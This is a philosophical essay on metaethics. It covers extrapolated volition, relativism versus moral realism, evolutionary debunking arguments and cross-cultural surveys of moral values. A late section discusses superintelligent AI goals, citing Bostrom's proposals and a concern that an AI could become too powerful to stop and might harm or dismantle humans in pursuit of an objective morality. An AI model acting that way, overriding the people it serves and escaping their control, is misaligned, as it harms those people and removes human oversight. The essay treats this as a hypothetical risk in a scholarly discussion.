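Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a later version of the theory and compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. No apple has a "six" label on it, but people can still miscount the apples, there can be six when nobody is looking, and a pill that makes someone see seven doesn't add one. The theory treats rightness as the output of a function like counting, but far more complicated. On this view, there is a fact about how right something is, so moral claims can be true or false. But a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could ignore every moral argument without reasoning incorrectly.

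Yudkowsky's parable of the pebble-sorters makes the same point about other species. The pebble-sorters care above all about putting pebbles into correct heaps. They approve of heaps of 7 or 13 and find a heap of 8 appalling. We can see that they approve of prime numbers, though they have never thought of the idea. They can also make mistakes, and might accept a heap of 91 until somebody laid it out as 7 rows of 13. So there are facts about which heaps are correct, and the pebble-sorters can learn more of them. Yudkowsky thinks that humans don't disagree with them about these facts. The two species could agree about which heaps are prime and which actions are right, but each would care about only one of these subjects.

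On one reading, this is objectivism. If "right" refers to a fixed calculation that condemns murder, then murder would be wrong even if every human being came to approve of it.

In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics read Yudkowsky's view as relativist. They argue that he seems to have singled out this calculation from countless possible ones because human brains carry it out, and that an alien with a different standard would have no reason to change it on learning about ours. One participant concludes that Yudkowsky just says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have".

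Yudkowsky agrees that a theory would be relativist if it explained rightness by referring to particular agents, but he denies that his theory does this. He argues that we should save a child because children should live and be happy, a reason that doesn't mention human preferences. Evolution explains why humans find this reason compelling, but doesn't make it a good reason. He doesn't say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it, as he thinks a relativist would have to.

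This separates Yudkowsky clearly from the actual-agreement view, but less clearly from some relativists. A relativist who thinks "wrong" implicitly refers to the speaker's standards can also hold those standards fixed when talking about people who have taken a pill, and would agree with Yudkowsky that no argument could persuade every possible mind. They would disagree mainly about whether a standard we pick out because it is ours deserves the name "morality" without qualification.

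The label has more serious consequences when humans disagree with each other. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a defender of slavery could use Yudkowsky's account of aliens against the abolitionists. He could say that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, so the abolitionists are talking about something else that they happen to care about. The 900 could dismiss the 100 in the same way. We would normally say instead that the two groups disagree about what is right, and that at least one of them is mistaken.

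Yudkowsky can say this too, provided that the 900 and the 100 have roughly the same calculation in mind. But the Arbital version fixes what "right" refers to separately for each person at each moment, by extrapolating that person. If an owner and a labourer would end up with different standards, they mean different things by the word. They are then unlike two people counting apples, who use the same function and can get different answers only if one of them has miscounted. The theory works much like objectivism among human beings if their extrapolated standards coincide, but otherwise it is closer to subjectivism than to relativism about a species.

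### Whether people would converge

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect human standards to overlap. People share most of their psychology, so if three people argue about how to divide a pie, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them. Many disagreements also depend on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also suggests that hostile wishes tend to cancel out while kind ones add up. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes were opposed, but people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted compatible things.

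The last argument works best when the hostile groups are about equally strong. In the town, the wishes of 900 owners could easily outweigh the opposing wishes of 100 labourers. Yudkowsky also doesn't claim that everyone would converge. One of the three people with the pie might be a psychopath who insists on all of it. Yudkowsky says that fairness would still be a third each, because fairness is not "what everyone thinks is fair". So when he hopes for agreement about fairness, he hopes that people will recognise what is fair, and doesn't think their agreement would make it fair.

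Wei Dai is less hopeful. In *Morality is Scary*, he argues that AI researchers tend to picture people as eager to correct their moral beliefs by careful thought. He thinks this describes moral philosophers better than it does most people, whose values come in large part from competing for status within their groups. If he is right, extra intelligence might only make people better at defending the values that earn them respect. Yudkowsky could reply that many people would be embarrassed to discover such a motive in themselves, and that the AI would then discount it. But this reply doesn't cover an owner who was proud of his standing among the 900 and wanted it to shape his values.

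Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill took up the question again in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Such a future need not be hard to reach if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether future people would converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it.

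Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on a good view. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view might be too strange to motivate people. If there are none, people who start from different values are unlikely to end up with the same highly specific ones. They think it more plausible that some people will converge on a good view and get much of what they want by trading with the rest. If a few rich people in the town cared intensely about the labourers and most owners cared only about money, the few could buy the bonds and cancel them. But an owner who learned how much these people cared would have a reason to threaten to treat his labourers worse unless the buyers paid him more.

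Trade doesn't require people's extrapolated wishes to agree, which is one argument for starting with it rather than with CEV. Yudkowsky accepted compromise when people make ordinary rules, but he didn't want to build it into the rules for changing the rules. If people had to compromise about whether to stop compromising, he thought they would almost never be able to stop.

These doubts about convergence weaken some uses of CEV more than others. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a CEV to give humanity emergency help, such as protection from extinction, and leave most decisions to them. People with very different moral views could agree on that. They would be much less likely to agree on a complete account of the best future, and might still disagree about the status of bonded labour.

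### Whose wishes count, and how to combine them

If people's extrapolated wishes differ, the AI needs a way to combine them. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines the same problem for theories on which moral facts depend on what a group of ideal advisors would prefer. Majority voting seems a natural method, but it can go round in circles. Imagine three advisors who rank three options for the town:

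| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advisor | End bonded labour | Limit it to six years | Leave it alone |
| Second advisor | Limit it to six years | Leave it alone | End bonded labour |
| Third advisor | Leave it alone | End bonded labour | Limit it to six years |

By two votes to one, ending bonded labour beats limiting it, limiting it beats leaving it alone, and leaving it alone beats ending it. The vote therefore doesn't identify a best option.

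Adler asks which methods would work whatever rankings the advisors had. He requires that all advisors count equally, and that an option be morally better than another if they all prefer it. The comparison between two options must depend only on how the advisors rank those two. The moral ranking can't go in circles, but it may leave some pairs of options unranked. When there are more than two options, only one method meets all his conditions, which he calls the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks so. A single extrapolated owner who preferred to keep bonded labour could therefore prevent bonded labour from counting as worse than abolition.

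CEV can avoid this result because it takes account of how strongly people want things, whereas under Adler's conditions only the order of their preferences matters. But the AI then has to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Suppose it adds them up. If each of the 100 labourers wants freedom with a strength of 90, and each of the 900 owners wants to keep the practice with a strength of 8, the labourers win by 9,000 to 7,200. If each owner's wish really has a strength of 12, the owners win by 10,800 to 9,000. Even with a complete scan of everyone's brain, someone would still have to decide what counts as two people wanting something equally strongly.

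The choice of whose wishes to include comes even earlier. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include chimpanzees later. He prefers this to giving each individual a separate extrapolation that nobody else can overrule. One reason is that a collective procedure could hand power to individuals, but separate individuals might never be able to return to a collective procedure. Another is that a six-month-old baby may not want to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn it into a very intelligent infant. A collective procedure would also count adults' wishes.

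Extrapolation can't make this first choice, because the AI needs a list of people before it can extrapolate their wishes. If the list contained only the 900, their extrapolated wishes would determine whether to add the 100, and the answer might be different if all 1,000 had been on the list from the start. Yudkowsky acknowledges this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He defends including everyone partly because it gives people less reason to fight over the AI. That is a good reason to include people who could fight, but it doesn't apply to babies or chimpanzees, and it might not apply to the 100 if they were too weak to try.

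Yudkowsky's better argument, the one about al-Qaeda, is that programmers should follow the advice they would give to people whose values they reject. An owner who took that argument seriously would include the labourers among the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. But he has to care about being fair to them before the AI extrapolates anyone's wishes. If he doesn't and leaves them out, the AI can't use their wishes to correct him.

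## The case for a standard that no agreement can change

Objectivists say that an owner who leaves the labourers off the AI's list has made a mistake, even if extrapolating everyone else's wishes would never reveal it. Philosophers usually call objectivism "moral realism".

### Torture that everyone approves of

The most familiar argument for objectivism asks what would be true if people's attitudes were different:

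1. Torturing people for fun is wrong.
2. It would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.
3. If people's acceptance determined what is wrong, torture for fun would not be wrong if everyone approved of it.
4. So people's acceptance doesn't determine what is wrong.
5. So at least one moral judgement is true whatever any group accepts.

The last step assumes that if universal approval couldn't make torture permissible, the approval of a smaller group couldn't either. Since the victims' consent might change the circumstances, the argument has to be about a world where everyone accepts that people may torture others against their will. In that world, the victims accept the general rule but still beg their torturers to stop.

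Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch supports it by pointing out that top hats would be in fashion if we all wore and admired them, but smoking would still cause cancer if we all thought it was harmless. Enoch thinks sex discrimination is like smoking because it would still be wrong if everyone accepted it, which is why we would want a society that accepted it to change. Even some critics of realism agree about cases like this. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* (2016), Melis Erdur writes that if most people approved of genocide, they would be morally corrupt and genocide would still be impermissible.

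Enoch bases another test on a joke. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because a child who liked spinach would have no reason to avoid it. But it isn't funny when a man says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. His relief makes sense, as does being glad you weren't taught that the sun goes round the earth.

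A relativist can try to accept the second premise by adopting the rigid reading, on which we judge the imagined world by our own present standards. Someone who holds the ideal-agreement view can instead reject the third premise, because people who approve of torture may not know what it is like or have thought about it enough. To reply, the objectivist has to imagine people who know exactly what the victims feel, have reflected for as long as they like, and still approve. Many of us would say they are wrong too. But we might reasonably be less sure of our judgement about people so unlike us, and a defender of ideal agreement can deny that anyone who met the right conditions would approve.

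Enoch points out a limit of his tests. Many religious people think that the doctrines of their faith would be true even if everyone stopped believing them. This shows what kind of truth the doctrines would need to have, but not that they are true. In the same way, Enoch says, the tests establish that moral judgements purport to be objective. An error theorist, who thinks that all such judgements are false, can agree with that and reject the first premise. Relativists can't reject it, because they hold that many moral judgements are true. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to relativism than to error theory.

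### When to compromise and when to stand firm

Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) contains a different argument, about how we should behave when we disagree. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should flip a coin or take turns. If one insisted on tennis just because he preferred it, he would be treating his own preferences as more important than his friend's. Enoch's principle of "Impartiality" is that when a conflict is due to mere preferences, the parties should look for an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand firm.

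Factual disagreements are often different. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, give the example of two people who have to defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other thinks they should cut the blue one, which would set off the bomb. The first person shouldn't agree to settle it by flipping a coin.

Now suppose two researchers must choose between two ways of doing an experiment on animals, one of which is slightly cheaper but would cause the animals serious suffering. The first researcher objects to the cheaper way because she thinks animal suffering is bad, while the second thinks it doesn't matter. It seems the first may stand firm, as she could about the bomb. But if moral judgements only reported preferences, this would be a conflict of preferences, and she ought to accept a coin toss. Enoch concludes that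 moral judgements are not like preferences.

Enoch admits that nobody holds quite so crude a theory of moral judgement. According to *Robust realism* (2026), a course handout on his arguments, the force of those arguments therefore depends on whether they also apply to more serious theories. Enoch thinks they apply to any theory that makes moral facts depend on our attitudes.

The actual-agreement view can easily handle a dispute between two residents of one town, because the town's code can settle it, but disputes between groups are harder. Suppose the town is about to merge with the neighbouring town that wants every bonded labourer freed, and the two must settle on one policy. The neighbours seem entitled to refuse an offer to free 50 of the 100 labourers, or to free all of them in alternate years. Yet if neither code is better than the other, both offers might seem fair.

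Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that preferences and moral judgements differ in the way Enoch's argument requires. People often have conflicting preferences without any pressure to compromise. If you want Syracuse to win a lacrosse match and I want Cornell to win, neither of us has to become neutral. The two friends should compromise because they both care more about spending the afternoon together than about how they spend it. Moral disagreements can also call for compromise. Suppose two people can save a child only if they act together, and they disagree about which of two equally reliable methods is morally a little better. If they can't persuade each other, they should flip a coin.

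Manne and Sobel suggest that we may stand firm when it is important that we get our way, whether or not the disagreement is moral. Jack and Jill, who are married, eat dinner together every evening, and Jack wants to start having shrimp. Jill may refuse if she thinks eating shrimp is wrong, but she may also refuse if she just finds shrimp disgusting. Two volunteers who disagree about whether it is morally better to help a film society or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers should compromise, because their disagreement is minor even though it is moral.

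An objectivist will ask what makes something important. If it is important only because somebody cares about it, a man who loves hurting animals can say that getting his way is important too. Manne and Sobel accept that this may be a problem for a crude subjectivist, but they think it is an open question whether more sophisticated theories can explain why some things matter beyond mattering to a particular person.

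In his review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, Sepielli explains our reaction to such cases without giving up impartiality. If you and I find a stray dog, and you want to torture it, I shouldn't split the difference with you. The dog also has a stake in what we do, so a solution that considers only you and me isn't impartial. Enoch, replying to a similar suggestion, says that your wish to torture the dog is no reason at all to do it, whereas this explanation would make it a weak reason that the dog's interests outweigh. Sepielli answers that we can count everyone, as impartiality requires, without giving any weight to cruel preferences.

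This explains why it would be wrong to free only half the labourers in the merger, since they have far more at stake than either town's leaders. But the explanation relies on a standard that gives full weight to the labourers' interests, and the code of the 900 doesn't do that. A relativist can say that the neighbours are applying their own code, but he then has to explain why they may insist on it when, by his own account, it isn't better than the other one.

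Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply on the relativist's behalf that moral standards help people to cooperate when their preferences conflict, so a moral judgement already takes those preferences into account. Treating the judgement as one more preference to bargain over would defeat that purpose. This is a plausible account of why people don't trade away their moral convictions, but it applies equally to both towns. Enoch's argument therefore seems to succeed against the idea that moral judgements are like tastes in restaurants. A relativist who gives shared standards a special role can answer it, but must then accept that the 900 have as much right to hold out as the neighbours.

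### Whether moral facts would be too strange

J. L. Mackie agreed with objectivists that moral judgements are claims about objective facts. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that these claims are false, because objective moral facts would be unlike anything else we know of. The fact that a bridge is unsafe gives you a reason to stay off it if you want to go on living. An objective moral fact would give you a reason to act no matter what you wanted. We would also need some special ability to detect such facts, since we can't see or measure them. Finally, we say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, but Mackie found it mysterious what real connection between the moral fact and the ordinary one this "because" could refer to.

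One reply is that the same doubts would undermine facts about what we have reason to believe. Suppose the town's ledger records that a labourer has repaid his debt, and three witnesses confirm it. His owner then has a reason to believe that the debt is paid, whether or not he wants to believe it. Nobody can see or measure this reason. If such facts are too strange to exist, nobody has any reason to believe anything, including Mackie's conclusion. Terence Cuneo defends an argument of this kind in *The Normative Web* (2007).

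An error theorist can accept this and say that his theory is true even though nobody has a reason, in the objectivist's sense, to believe it. This is consistent, but it makes it hard to see what he is doing when he offers arguments. A less drastic response is to explain reasons for belief in terms of evidence and the desire for true beliefs. The ledger and the witnesses make it very probable that the labourer has paid, so anyone who wants true beliefs, as nearly everyone does, should believe that he has. A similar explanation doesn't seem to work for a duty to free someone, because that duty is supposed to bind even people who don't care about him.

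The objectivist can answer that the owner would be unreasonable to ignore the evidence even if he didn't care about the truth. I find this fairly convincing. It shows that we can't dismiss a fact simply because it applies to us whatever we want, unless we give up much more than morality. But it doesn't establish any moral facts.

Gilbert Harman raised the related problem that moral facts don't seem to explain anything we observe. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may need a proton to explain it. But if you see children set fire to a cat and judge that they are doing wrong, we can explain your judgement by your upbringing and psychology, whether or not they are doing wrong.

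Enoch replies that we are justified in believing in things we need for deliberation, as well as things we need for explanation. When you deliberate about whether to leave your job, you suppose that there is a right answer, which you don't do when you pick one of two identical tins from a shelf. He argues that we can no more give up deliberating than we can give up explaining, so we are as justified in believing in the facts we must assume when we deliberate as we are in believing in electrons. Sepielli suggests that objective reasons might instead be an illusion, like the stick in water that looks bent even to people who know it is straight. *Robust realism* adds that we can check scientific theories by their predictions, while deliberation has no comparable record of success.

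Some objectivists prefer a less demanding account of moral facts. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, rejects the assumption that all moral facts are about a distinctive kind of reason for action. He defends the view that there are moral facts about what is good and bad, but none about reasons or obligations. Bonded labour could then be bad whatever anyone thought of it. This view avoids much of what Mackie found strange, but it gives up the claim that the 900 are obliged to stop.

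### Whether evolution could have led us to the truth

Even if there are objective moral facts, we might be unable to know them. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. We tend to think we should look after our children and return favours, and creatures with these attitudes left more descendants. Darwin suggested that if people had been raised in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

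Objectivists have to explain how these evolved attitudes relate to the moral facts. Suppose first that there is no relation. Our attitudes could then match the facts only by luck. If evolution had given us answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of getting all ten right would be 1 in 1,024.

Suppose instead that our ancestors evolved an ability to detect moral facts because it helped them survive. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, which is enough to explain why we value such care without assuming that it is objectively good.

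The actual-agreement view doesn't face this problem. If evolved attitudes have shaped our moral codes, and those codes make our judgements true, we don't need luck for our judgements to match the truth.

Enoch replies that a third factor may explain the match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution tends to produce creatures that survive, and creatures are more likely to survive if they believe that survival and whatever promotes it are good. So evolution has pushed our beliefs towards the truth, even though the moral facts and our beliefs had no effect on each other.

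Björnsson and Francén Olinder think this is too easy, because anyone who assumes that their own values are correct can explain how they came to have correct values. Darwin's imaginary sisters could say that killing brothers is good and that evolution had fortunately led them to believe it. Björnsson and Francén Olinder also point out that on Enoch's view we would find our moral beliefs just as plausible if they were false, so their plausibility doesn't indicate that they are true. Enoch responds that we should be more confident that racial discrimination is unjust than in any theory of knowledge that implies we can't know this.

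Objectivists can also say that people have reasoned their way beyond what evolution gave them. Natural selection probably didn't favour concern for strangers on other continents, but many people now think that strangers matter as much as their neighbours do. Reasoning has similarly taken us from a crude sense of number to advanced mathematics. This argument helps, but moral reasoning has to begin with some moral judgements, and if those are badly wrong, making our other judgements consistent with them won't correct them.

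Street's argument is a bigger problem for some objectivists than for others. Someone who thinks that goodness is a natural property, such as pleasure, can explain why we would be able to recognise it. I think the argument is serious for those who, like Enoch, think that moral facts are something over and above natural facts. It gives them a reason to be less sure that they know what the objective standard is, though it doesn't show that there isn't one.

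### Whether an independent fact is the wrong kind of reason

If our moral judgements could be badly wrong, the moral truth might be horrible. In *The Moral Void*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky asks what you would do if you found a stone tablet in the fabric of the universe, inscribed with the claim that pain is good. He suggests thinking about what you had hoped to find written there, and then doing that. He also asks why you should follow an external morality if it required you to kill people.

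He worries that the word "morality" can switch off people's consciences, as religion sometimes does. In 1966 the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the Biblical story in which Joshua's army kills everyone in Jericho, and 66 per cent of them approved of what Joshua did. When he gave another 168 children the same story with a Chinese general in place of Joshua, only 7 per cent approved. The children's loyalty to the heroes of their own tradition may partly explain the difference, but the study still suggests that people will accept terrible acts if the right authority seems to be behind them.

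One reader commented that if the tablet said pain was good, he would conclude that his intuition was mistaken. He didn't think he could write his own tablet to suit his intuitions, because a psychopath could do the same. Yudkowsky once held a similar view. *Could Anything Be Right?* describes how he thought that morality might require human extinction, and saw no virtue in resisting if it did. An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson helped him reject this view. If you think that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds, you aren't thinking about beavers at all, so you don't have false beliefs about them. Similarly, a standard that conflicted with nearly everything we believe about right and wrong wouldn't be a standard of right and wrong. An objectivist can use this reply too, although we could still be badly mistaken about particular questions.

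Erdur's objection would still apply if the tablet read "Genocide is wrong." She argues that genocide is wrong mainly because of the suffering and loss it involves, whether or not an independent reality confirms that these are bad. She thinks realists make a moral mistake by treating that confirmation as what ultimately matters.

Objectivists complain that explaining a wrong by appeal to agreement leaves out the person wronged. If you ask a labourer why it is wrong to hold him in bondage, he might say that he can't leave, that he rarely sees his family and that his children will inherit the debt. It would be strange to reply that what really makes it wrong is that people have agreed to forbid it. It would be just as strange to cite a fact in some independent moral reality, because that explanation leaves him out too.

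Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that "because" has two meanings here. Suppose we ask Newton why an object is still at rest, and he says that no force has acted on it. If we ask why again, he will cite the law of inertia. If he then added that an independent reality makes the law true, he would be moving from physics to a claim about what sort of thing a law of physics is. In the same way, suffering is the moral reason why genocide is wrong, and realism is a theory about what sort of fact this is, so the two explanations don't compete. *Normative vs Metaethical (constitutive) Wrong-making* (2015), a blog post about Erdur's paper, draws a similar distinction.

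This reply seems good, but relativists can use it too. They can agree that bonded labour is wrong because of what it does to the labourers, and say that a group's acceptance explains what it is for such effects to matter morally. So if Blanchard's distinction rescues realism, objectivists can't refute relativism just by saying that agreement is the wrong kind of reason.

Objectivists can still use the counterfactual argument. On the actual-agreement view, slavery became wrong only when people stopped accepting it. Objectivists usually think that basic moral truths couldn't have been different, just as 7 had to be prime. If so, the tablet couldn't have read "pain is good", and anyone who seemed to see those words on it should suspect a trick. We might still discover that we had been wrong about what morality requires. But as Blanchard says, there is nothing objectionable about being prepared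 to think something is wrong if it is wrong. *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?* (Golub 2021) also concludes that no version of the moral argument against realism is likely to succeed.

Erdur doesn't want us to go back to relativism. Asked whether what we ought to do depends on our attitudes or is independent of them, she answers "Neither". She thinks we should stop once we have given our best moral reasons, because anything we add will be less convincing than what we have said. In a later article, *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she argues that the real question is whether to stand firm in our strongest moral convictions. Standing firm is sensible for someone who opposes slavery, but the 900 can also stand firm and decline to say more. Erdur's approach gives us no further way to explain why they would be mistaken.

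### What philosophers believe

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent anti-realism.

These figures don't measure how many philosophers think that agreement can make actions right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains, anti-realists include both people who deny that there are moral facts and people who think the facts aren't objective, and only some of the second group are relativists. "Realist" is also a loose term, and a philosopher who agrees with Copp that a society's needs and values determine its moral facts might well choose it.

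The opinions of experts are evidence, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they haven't reached their views independently. Philosophers read many of the same books, and people who think that moral questions have real answers may be more likely to take up moral philosophy. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* criticises members of the LessWrong forum for being extremely confident that robust moral realism is false when a large share of philosophers disagree. The criticism is fair, but a quarter of philosophers disagree with realists, so realists shouldn't be extremely confident either.

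### Two objectivist goals for a superintelligent AI

We can usually live with this uncertainty, because nobody has enough power to impose one moral theory on everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm's paper reports the concern that an AI might become too powerful for people to stop it from achieving its goals. Its designers would have to decide what it should do about morality before anyone knew whether objectivism was true.

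Bostrom discusses two objectivist proposals in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The first, which he calls "moral rightness", is to build an AI that does whatever is morally right. Its designers wouldn't need to know what is right, because the AI would be better at working that out. They also wouldn't have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. If bonded labour is objectively wrong, the AI would count it as wrong even if the extrapolated wishes of all 1,000 people in the town favoured it. But the designers would have to get the AI to understand what "morally right" means, and philosophers disagree about that.

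Bostrom calls the second proposal "moral permissibility". The AI would rule out anything morally impermissible and choose among the remaining options according to humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. If morality allowed several ways of helping the town's poor to borrow money, people's wishes would decide between them. Under the first proposal, the AI would look for the morally best way, even if everyone preferred another.

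| | Moral rightness | Moral permissibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Whatever is morally right | What people's extrapolated wishes favour, within what is morally permissible |
| If there is no objective morality | Follows a backup instruction, such as to carry out CEV or shut down | Shuts down in a controlled way |
| If there is one | May impose large sacrifices on people | Leaves people free to choose, unless morality is very demanding |

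The backup instructions matter because an AI whose only goal was to obey a non-existent standard might do nothing, or something its designers never intended. In Bostrom's version of moral permissibility, the AI would also shut down if its instructions turned out to have no clear meaning, or if it had been wrong to build an AI with this goal.

If there is an objective morality, acting on it could do human beings great harm. Suppose the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure. Human bodies are probably not the most efficient way to produce it, so an AI that did what was right might take us apart, along with everything else it could reach, and use the material to make whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Requiring only that the AI's actions be morally permissible wouldn't save us, because on this theory the best action is the only permissible one. That requirement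 would protect us only if morality were less demanding and allowed people to give some priority to their own lives.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would leave our galaxy to us and use the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure. If there are about a hundred billion other galaxies, this would sacrifice only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible good, and humans could have flourishing civilisations for billions of years. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this even if it were morally impermissible, and that someone could prefer it while still caring a great deal about morality. On the strict theory, though, keeping the galaxy would be wrong even if every human agreed to it.

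## Whether moral disagreement supports relativism

If some moral judgements are true whatever anyone accepts, objectivists need to explain why people disagree about them so much. Many relativists think their own view explains it better. Their argument has three steps:

1. Societies disagree about fundamental moral questions.
2. Many of these disagreements would remain if everyone corrected their factual and logical errors.
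3. Relativism explains this better than its rivals do.

So, they conclude, relativism is probably true.

The first step requires a fundamental disagreement, which is one about moral standards themselves, as when the 900 put repayment ahead of liberty and the neighbouring town puts liberty first. A difference in customs isn't enough. The Greeks and the Callatiae in Herodotus's story treated their dead fathers' bodies differently, but both may have been trying to honour them. The second step is about what people would think in conditions that rarely hold, so a survey of what they think now can't establish it. The third step requires comparing relativism with every rival view, including the view that there are no moral truths.

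### Surveys of many societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. In 962 cases, a paragraph showed whether people thought one of the seven behaviours good or bad, and in 961 of those they thought it good. In the remaining case, the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

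This is good evidence against the claim that societies have no moral values in common. But the categories are very broad. Reciprocity includes both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands revenge and one that demands forgiveness would both count as approving of reciprocity. A mention of "property rights" was enough to count as approval of respecting property, and Curry and colleagues note that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. Bonded labour would hardly show up in such a survey. The town and its neighbours could both approve of paying debts and respecting property, and still disagree about the 100.

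The paper acknowledges that the study couldn't measure how strongly people held these values or what they did when the values conflicted. It reports an impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. Wong, in a comment printed with the paper, gives an example from within one tradition. Confucius said that a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both could approve of family loyalty and respect for property and still disagree about which comes first. Relativists like Wong base their case on disagreements of this kind.

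In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven behaviours, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the earlier hand coding to estimate from these counts which values each society held. In the later study, bravery also included generosity.

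| Behaviour valued | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 societies | Word count, all 256 societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Being brave | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

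The word count is a crude measure. In the original 60 societies, it flagged 579 paragraphs as expressing family values, but only 110 of these were among the 138 that human coders had identified. It can show that descriptions of ethics worldwide mention the same subjects, but it is much weaker evidence that people everywhere approve of the same things.

Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs, which show how hard it is to establish what a society values. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo think people must repay every debt, while another wrote that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate. A third reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Whether the !Kung disagree about bravery with the Maasai, who respect warriors, depends on what the word means. Both may value bravery if it means facing difficulty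 for the sake of something good, but the !Kung seem not to if it means facing death in battle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about warriors and pacifists, who can both praise courage while admiring very different acts.

In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues reported a study of ten societies, eight of them small-scale. They told people stories in which someone did something harmful, such as taking another person's bag, deliberately or by mistake, and asked how bad it was. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or excuses, but the amount varied greatly. Intentions mattered a lot to people in Los Angeles and very little to people on the Fijian island of Yasawa. These societies appear to disagree about something as basic as what makes a person blameworthy.

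*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same pattern of preferences appeared in every country, but its strength varied. *Moral Universalism* used surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries to study how differently people think we should treat strangers and those close to us. Views varied widely both between and within countries.

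The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first step. Societies seem to approve of many of the same things but weigh them differently. The variation within countries is a difficulty for the actual-agreement view, though, because it suggests that many of the disagreements a relativist wants to explain are between members of the same society.

### Explanations that leave objectivism standing

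Objectivists can accept all these differences but deny that they are fundamental. People may be applying the same standard in different circumstances. Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice one person for several in countries with low relational mobility, where friends and partners are hard to replace. Someone who can't easily find new friends has more reason to avoid looking like a person who would sacrifice them. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) similarly connects moral differences with a society's history, religion, surroundings and institutions.

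Differences in factual or religious belief may explain other moral disagreements. Two people can agree that it is wrong to harm a being with a soul but disagree about which beings have souls. Barrett's result might have a similar explanation. Anthropologists have reported that people in several Pacific societies, including Yasawa, avoid speculating about what others are thinking. If they believe that nobody can know another person's intentions, they have a reason to judge by results. The stories made the person's intentions clear, but people may still have followed habits that work well in everyday life.

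Self-interest is the obvious explanation for the 900. In another comment on Curry's paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the one who did less thought it fairer to divide it equally.

Relativists reply that these explanations don't cover every case. Interests may have pushed the two players towards different rules, but people with no money at stake also disagree about whether equal or proportional shares are fairer. Someone also has to show that self-interest causes the disagreement, and the Stanford entry cites an argument by Seipel that this is difficult to establish empirically. We know that the 900 profit from bonded labour, but not whether they would reject it if they didn't. A better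 test would be whether a third town with no bonded labourers and nothing to gain from the practice still thought it right.

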